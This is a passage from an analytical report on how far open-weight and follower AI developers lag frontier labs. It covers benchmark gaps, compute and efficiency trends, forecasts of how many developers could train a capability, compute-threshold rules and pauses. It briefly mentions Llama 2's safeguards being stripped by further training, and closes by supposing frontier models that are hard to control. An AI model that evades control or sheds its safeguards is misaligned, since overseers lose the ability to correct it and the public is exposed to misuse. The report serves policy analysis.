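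CAISI's study of DeepSeek V4 Pro found a similar difference. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old. On the tests CAISI had committed to before seeing any results, V4 Pro was closer to GPT-5, then eight months old. The table shows some of CAISI's scores.

| Test | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
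|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | Public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Public | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 44% | 60% | 78% |

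The privacy of test questions doesn't explain the whole pattern. The questions in the cybersecurity test are public, yet V4 Pro was far behind on it. The science and mathematics tests are now so easy for current models that little gap can appear. Difficult tests with many steps show larger gaps, and many private tests are like this. On CAISI's combined scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which means about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

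The same model can lag by different amounts in different fields. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, then six months old, in overall ability, and with Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, in cyber ability. Z.ai said that the model's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On the private PortBench, it scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October 2026, partly so that models would gain less from being tuned to public test questions. The Chinese news site ITHome reports that tests with private questions or hidden answers make up 60% of the new version's weight. The best open-weight model trailed the leading model by 3 points on the old version and by 12 on the new one.

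The 12-point gap is between Claude Opus 5.5, at 58 points, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 46. Moonshot AI had not yet released K3.1 Pro's weights, and the best models available to download that day, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 32, which is 26 points behind Opus 5.5. But the 12-point gap may overstate the effect of private questions, because Artificial Analysis also gave much more weight to long agentic tasks, and closed models are stronger at those anyway.

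Other problems could make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. Researchers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose software may slightly worsen the results. CAISI avoided this by running the models on chips it rented, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score as a check. Ihle and colleagues also point out that some private benchmarks are not fully private. For example, OpenAI had access to some of the questions in the mathematics test FrontierMath, which could have helped closed models reach a score earlier.

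Ihle and colleagues nevertheless suspect that the lag is even longer on real work than on private tests. Large closed laboratories have more business customers and get more feedback from them, and may depend less on benchmark scores. Training on a stronger model's outputs may also widen the difference between real work and tests, since developers usually collect those outputs for the skills they want to improve. The researchers call this speculation, and there is no good measurement of the lag on ordinary paid work.

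### Tests that open-weight models lead

A developer can be months behind overall and still lead on some tests. Kimi K3 reached first place on Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. On the new Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro has the best score, 67%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, while Google's newer flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 25.7%.

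None of these results holds for the whole index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine tests in four categories, and no model leads on all nine. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard academic questions, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. Someone who reports only an open-weight model's best test will conclude that the lag has disappeared.

Arena's rankings are also limited because they depend on which answers people prefer. Help Net Security's *Nearly half of open-source AI projects never reach production* (2026) reports that the average gap between open-weight and closed models on Arena's chatbot leaderboard has narrowed to 3.3 points. The open-weight models are about level at programming and general knowledge, but remain behind at reasoning, finding information in long texts, and agentic tasks. People may not notice those weaknesses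 in a short conversation, just as they once rated models that imitated ChatGPT almost as highly as ChatGPT.

Open-weight models do often cost less to run. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro's attacks did not get as far, but about 70 of its runs would cost the same as one Opus run.

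### What a stable lag shows

The lag used to be longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier analysis based on Ihle's private WeirdML test, found that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. Ihle and colleagues found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. On Epoch AI's index it has changed less, from three months to four, and on AISI's cyber tests it shrank until the middle of 2026. On most measures, open-weight models have stayed within a year of the leaders since R1, with no clear sign that they will catch up.

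The waiting-time formula from earlier, ln(k)/ln(g), gives two possible reasons for a short lag. The lag could be short because g, the factor by which required compute falls each year, is large, as it would be if methods spread quickly and followers learned from stronger models' outputs. It could also have stayed short because k, the compute gap, has not grown much. A steady lag fits both, so we can't tell from it which matters more.

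Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and GPT-5 with 6.6 × 10^25, about eleven times as much, although it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. If K2.5 matched GPT-5 within 5.7 months, the compute needed for that level of performance fell at a rate of roughly 170-fold a year. The table applies the same reasoning to a gap of exactly tenfold.

| Lag | Fall in compute per year that the lag implies |
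|---|---|
| 4 months | 1,000× |
| 6 months | 100× |
| 8 months | 32× |
| 10 months | 16× |

Scher measured a median fall of 16× a year and forecast about 20×. The lags on private tests are consistent with his estimates, but the lags on public tests would require much faster progress than almost anyone has found, which is a reason to trust the private tests more. However, some lags may be short only because the leading model, such as xAI's Grok 4, was inefficient.

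Anson Ho at Epoch AI thinks the lag has stayed steady mostly because the gap in compute has, though he calls this a weak guess. The gap in training compute has grown, but not dramatically, and outsiders have little data on companies' total compute budgets. He concludes that new discoveries, copied methods and distillation together can partly make up for a tenfold compute gap, but probably not fully unless there is another breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

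If Ho is right, the lag should grow when the compute gap does. If the training compute needed to match a given capability falls 20-fold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute waits about nine months, and one with a thirtieth waits about fourteen. Leading American companies are building much larger data centres, while Chinese companies face tighter limits on buying and renting chips. Ho expects little narrowing over the next two or three years. Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

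By late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index with 65 points, 18 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap had grown by six points in a month, but a single release from one closed laboratory can cause such a change. Tom's Hardware suggested that chip restrictions and new safeguards against distillation could cause Chinese models to fall up to nine months behind. Nobody has measured a lag that long on the current index.

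People have made similar mistakes in the other direction. Mozilla calculated that the time horizon of open-weight models doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in less than a year. In *Prediction*, a post for a company that runs open-weight models for customers, Jamie Dborin also extrapolated a shrinking lag and predicted a frontier-level open-weight model on 3 December 2026. A gap of 18 points in late November makes that very unlikely. A few releases can shrink the lag for a year without giving followers any way to pass the leaders.

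### Laboratories with far less money

All these measurements follow the best open-weight model at each date, so they describe a few well-funded companies. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to about $65 billion in July, according to CAISI. Kimi K2.5's training run would cost around $13 million at the chip speeds and prices used earlier, not counting experiments. A university group with eight H100s would need more than 90 years to repeat the run.

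Much less is known about smaller developers. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) describes a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Such openness is rare. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases provided the full data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Researchers in Lausanne also built a medical model with the Red Cross and are preparing clinical trials. That project shows what a small group can do in one field, but not how close the group is to the frontier in general.

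Ai2's fully open Olmo 3.1 gives a rough idea of how far behind a non-profit might be. In late 2025 it scored 18 points lower on the GPQA science questions than OpenAI's o1 had a year earlier, so it was at least a year behind on that test. Ai2 had far more chips than most universities, so a typical academic group that trained from scratch would be further behind.

For people who only want to use a model, the lag is shorter. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the best models. On the version of the Artificial Analysis index that Mozilla used in September 2026, the best open-weight model that fits on one server was 10 points below the leader. The best that fits on a single chip scored 40, which was 23 points below the leader. But a year and a half earlier, the best open-weight model of any size had scored only 22, according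 to Mozilla's chief technology officer.

Most people who download open-weight models lack the hardware to run the largest ones. Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's set-up for running it uses at least 64 chips. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-27B is a more realistic choice for one person. With each of its 27 billion parameters stored in four bits, it takes up about 14 gigabytes and fits on a good consumer graphics card. In late November it scored 20 points on the new index, compared with 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2.

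Epoch AI's finding of a year or less applies to running a capability on one chip, not to creating it with one chip.

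## How many developers could reach a given capability?

The lags in the previous section describe how soon the best followers match a leader. A government preparing for a dangerous capability also needs to know how many developers could train a model that has it. That number depends on the yearly rate of efficiency gains, which developers receive the gains, and how many of those developers already have nearly enough compute.

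### What published projections assume

In the model described earlier, Pilz and colleagues assume that budgets stay constant, that all developers have equal access to better technology, and that none use other developers' models. Dropping the first two assumptions favours the leaders. They accounted for most of the thirtyfold rise in AI companies' compute spending between 2013 and 2021, and Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips, which probably cost them less than outside customers pay. Other developers benefit if the third assumption is dropped, because a small company can pay to use or adapt a leader's model, and a capable thief could steal a closed one.

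Scharre (2024) projected training costs in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security. He assumed that the compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, the rate Ho and colleagues had estimated, and that everyone can use the methods that make this possible. He also assumed that the amount of computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, and that the cost of the largest training run doubles every 9.7 months.

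Under these assumptions, matching GPT-4 costs $50 million in 2022, $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. A frontier model costs $1.5 billion in 2026, and matching it costs $30 million in 2029 and $2 million in 2031. Scharre therefore expects an oligopoly at the frontier and a rapid spread of capabilities below it. He adds that capabilities would spread more slowly if the leading labs kept their methods secret, although other developers could still improve methods on smaller models.

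He repeated the projection for developers that can't buy better chips, for example because of export controls. By 2027, they pay about ten times as much as the leaders for the same computation, but they still receive better methods. At the rate of progress he uses, better methods offset that tenfold cost in about 2.3 years, which fits his conclusion that such developers stay two to three years behind. The projection ignores the engineering difficulty of training on large numbers of old chips.

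Some of Scharre's figures for these developers look too low. In his scenario, the cost of matching a 2026 frontier model falls from over $10 billion to about $50 million in four years through better methods alone. If the cost halved every 8.4 months, it would be about $190 million after four years. The $50 million figure fits only if the developers also get better chips, which his scenario assumes they don't.

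In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast the number of models, rather than developers, above a given training compute. They assumed that the total compute used for AI grows about 4.1× a year and that 30% to 40% of it goes into training models that companies release. They divided that training compute among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went into models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest.

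The median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306, and 81 models above 10^26, with an interval of 45 to 148. The forecast counts models by FLOP rather than ability, so it does not account for efficiency gains. A model that matched GPT-4 with a tenth of its compute would fall below both thresholds.

Kumar and Manning come closest to counting developers in their assumption about the share of a year's training compute that the largest model uses. At most two developers can train at that size if the share is half, and at most 20 if it is 5%. They let the share vary between these values and gave more weight to the lower ones because they expect more companies to train at the largest scale. Scharre expects rising costs to leave fewer companies training at that scale.

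### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Training a model with a given capability takes an amount of compute C today. Five leaders have that much, 15 followers have a tenth of C, 50 small companies have a hundredth and 200 university groups have a thousandth. The table shows how many of these 270 developers could train a model with the capability two years from now, first with fixed budgets and then with budgets that double every year.

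| Yearly efficiency gain | Developers able to reach it, fixed budgets | Developers able to reach it, budgets double yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 10× for everyone | 70 | 70 |
| 3× for everyone | 5 | 20 |
| 5× for followers, 2× for small companies and universities | 20 | 20 |
| None outside the leaders, who keep their methods secret | 5 | 5 |

If algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year, reaching the capability requires C/100 after two years, so the leaders, the followers and the small companies all have enough compute. University groups have a tenth of what they need.

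With a gain of 3× a year, the requirement falls to C/9 after two years. The followers have C/10, or 90% of what they need, and would reach the capability about five weeks later. If the gain were 3.2× a year, 20 developers could reach it after two years instead of five. Real budgets are spread more evenly than the four groups in this example, so a real count would rise more smoothly, but a forecast for a particular date is still sensitive to small errors in the rate.

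In the third row's scenario, the followers benefit more than the developers below them. They may have enough researchers to rebuild unpublished methods, and training runs large enough to benefit from methods that work best at scale. After two years, they have 2.5 times the compute they need. The small companies have 4% of what they need, and with fixed budgets they would take 6.6 years in total to reach the capability.

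Complete secrecy is an extreme case, because developers outside the leading group can discover some methods themselves, as Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* suggests. If their own research doubled their algorithmic efficiency each year and their budgets stayed fixed, they would reach the capability after 3.3 years.

Growing budgets help most when developers are already close to the compute requirement. If budgets double each year, followers end up with more compute than they need in the 3× case. In the secrecy case, they have 40% of the compute they need after two years and reach the capability after 3.3 years, even without better methods.

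### A fixed capability and the moving frontier

The number of developers at the frontier can fall while the number able to reach a fixed capability rises. Suppose only two of the five leaders keep increasing their training compute 5× a year, the rate the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the most compute-intensive models. Suppose also that everyone else's training compute doubles each year and that everyone's algorithmic efficiency triples each year.

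After two years, the largest training runs use 25 times C. Only two developers have enough compute for them, whereas five had enough for the largest runs at the start. The other three leaders have four times C, and the followers have 0.4 times C. But today's capability then requires only C/9, so 20 developers can reach it, up from five.

Mertens and colleagues found that compute drives most progress at the frontier, and they think progress may slow if compute grows more slowly. In the example, if the two front-runners stopped increasing their compute after the second year, the other three leaders would match the size of their runs about 2.6 years later.

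### Downloading instead of training

All these counts assume that each developer must train its own model. If one of them releases the parameters, the other 269 get the capability immediately, and so does anyone else with enough hardware to run the model. Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a small cluster to run.

The more developers can train a model, the more likely it is that one of them will release it. Scharre argues that, as the cost falls, somebody willing to publish the model will eventually be able to afford it. For example, if each developer able to train the model had an independent 5% chance of releasing it, the chance of at least one release would be 23% with five developers, 64% with 20 and 97% with 70. Real decisions aren't independent, since companies react to each other's releases, but going from five developers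 to 20 matters far more because it makes a release more likely than because it adds 15 models.

In the cases Scharre lists, the time between a breakthrough and an open equivalent has shrunk, from 35 months for AlphaFold to 14 months for GPT-3 and seven months for GPT-3.5. Safeguards offer little protection once a model is openly released. Someone removed those of Meta's Llama 2 with 19 hours of further training and posted the result online.

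A release is also very hard to undo. Barnett points out that unreleased models pose a similar problem, because a developer can't prove to a rival government that it has deleted every copy.

### Rules based on training compute

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it when he took office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Both thresholds use compute as a proxy for capability, but efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

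In the invented example with fixed budgets, suppose that a rule covers every training run of at least C. Its effect after two years depends on who received the gains:

- If everyone gained 10× a year, 65 new developers can train the dangerous model, and none of them can afford a run large enough for the rule to cover.
- If everyone gained 3× a year, only the leaders can train it, but they could do so in a run a ninth of the size that the rule covers.
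- If the followers gained 5× a year, all 15 of them can train it below the threshold.
- If the leaders kept their methods secret, the rule still works for everyone else. The leaders could train the model with much less than C, and a regulator who knew only the published methods would have no reason to expect it.

A regulator could lower the threshold as methods improve. After two years of tenfold annual gains, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to 10^23 to cover the same capability. A run of that size costs about $220,000 at the chip prices used earlier. Kumar and Manning found 54 notable models above 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2023, compared with four above 10^25, and their database probably misses many of the smaller ones. The regulator would have to supervise far more developers, including some whose models lack the capability because they use older methods.

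Scharre writes that a government could also raise the threshold as the largest runs grow, if it cares only about the most advanced models, or hold it at 10^26 FLOP to slow the spread of later capabilities. He projected that the largest runs would reach 10^28 FLOP in the late 2020s. Other developers would then need about five more years of efficiency gains to match models trained at that scale with a run of 10^26 FLOP.

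Kumar and Manning studied a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that a rule covering every new model within a factor of ten of that run would apply to 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. That stable number might suit a regulator with a fixed staff. The fixed thresholds cover more new models each year, and Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either hire more staff and lighten the duties on less risky models, or exclude some models altogether.

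A threshold that moves with the largest training run suits the risks of new capabilities but can miss the risks of older ones. In the example where two leaders pull ahead, the largest run is 25 times C, so a threshold set at a tenth of that covers all five leaders. It doesn't cover the 15 followers, who can now train the model that only the leaders could train two years earlier.

Training compute may also become a poor guide to a model's capabilities for reasons other than efficiency gains. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, argues that rules based on training compute may quickly go out of date, because capabilities depend increasingly on the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), nearly every major AI regulation assumes that larger pre-training runs are the main source of progress, and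 recent events have undermined that assumption.

A ban on large training runs faces the same problem as a reporting rule, with more at stake. Under the international agreement Barnett discusses, governments would prohibit runs above a threshold and put all large groups of AI chips in monitored data centres. As methods improve, a dangerous run needs fewer chips, so inspectors have to either monitor more of the world's hardware over time or monitor a very large share of it from the start. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also explains this problem.

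Barnett therefore argues that governments would have to restrict research into better methods to hold back AI for more than a few months. He suggests tracking and regularly interviewing the fairly small number of researchers who can advance the frontier. This monitoring would be much less effective if AI systems did the research. He considers past algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could in principle take back chips.

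Governments could also limit the compute available for research. In his earlier paper, Barnett considered a monthly budget of, for example, 10^21 FLOP for each researcher or company, but he expected governments to need other legal measures as well.

### How long leaders' caution lasts

If the five leaders in the example agree not to build the dangerous model, they delay the capability only until the first follower can afford to develop it. The table gives that delay in years.

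| Followers' yearly efficiency gain | Fixed budgets | Budgets double yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 5× | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 3× | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| None | No end | 3.3 |

The leaders can partly control which row applies. If they stop training larger models but keep publishing better methods, they shorten their own delay.

Refusing to build the model probably delays followers longer than building it and keeping it private, because an unbuilt model gives them no outputs to train on and no proof that the capability is attainable. The published catch-up rates and the lags of four to ten months on most 2026 tests come from cases in which a leader had already succeeded, so they may overstate how quickly a follower could reach a capability that no one had reached before. The lags suggest that keeping a finished model private would delay a well-funded follower by months rather than years.

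The delay also requires every leader to take part. Pilz and colleagues expect a coordinated pause to work only while few developers have access to the capability. A longer pause would need global coordination and close oversight of large computing clusters, and even that might not be enough.

Leaders may also fail to notice a dangerous capability until after a model's release. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities to emerge in the largest general-purpose models, but some may first appear in specialised biological models, which need far less compute. They put the original AlphaFold's training compute at about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of GPT-3's. A limit on large training runs wouldn't cover such a model, and the leaders' caution wouldn't delay it.

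### Preparing defences in the meantime

A delay of a year or two can be valuable even if the capability eventually spreads. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious users. Leaders could use this time to test their models and tell governments what they find. They could also use their more advanced models to build defences, for example by finding and repairing software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Even if other developers' models became equally good, the leaders could run many more copies.

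Whether more capable models can protect against misuse of weaker ones depends on the balance between attack and defence in each field. In cybersecurity, a better model may find a flaw first, so the software's owner can repair it. In biology, a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that somebody designed with a weaker one. Governments can still control what an attacker needs besides the model, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

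The defender's advantage is largest against individuals and smallest against states or large companies with almost as much compute as the defender. Defending people can require powers that a company doesn't have. A system that protects a network may need permission to act without human approval, and one that detects AI-written manipulation might have to read private messages. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments contract companies to build such defences, since they may not do so on their own.

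In the example, a leader that discovers the capability today has one year to prepare if the followers gain 10× a year, and about two years if they gain 3×. If it publishes the model's parameters, it has no time to prepare, so Pilz and colleagues recommend sharing them only with responsible researchers.

Defence would be much harder if the most capable models were themselves dangerous because they were difficult to control. The leading developers could not safely use them for protection. A leader that recognised the problem could refuse to deploy its model, but efficiency gains would keep increasing the number of developers able to train a similar one. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare ways to limit such capabilities before they appear, including moratoria on particular areas of research.
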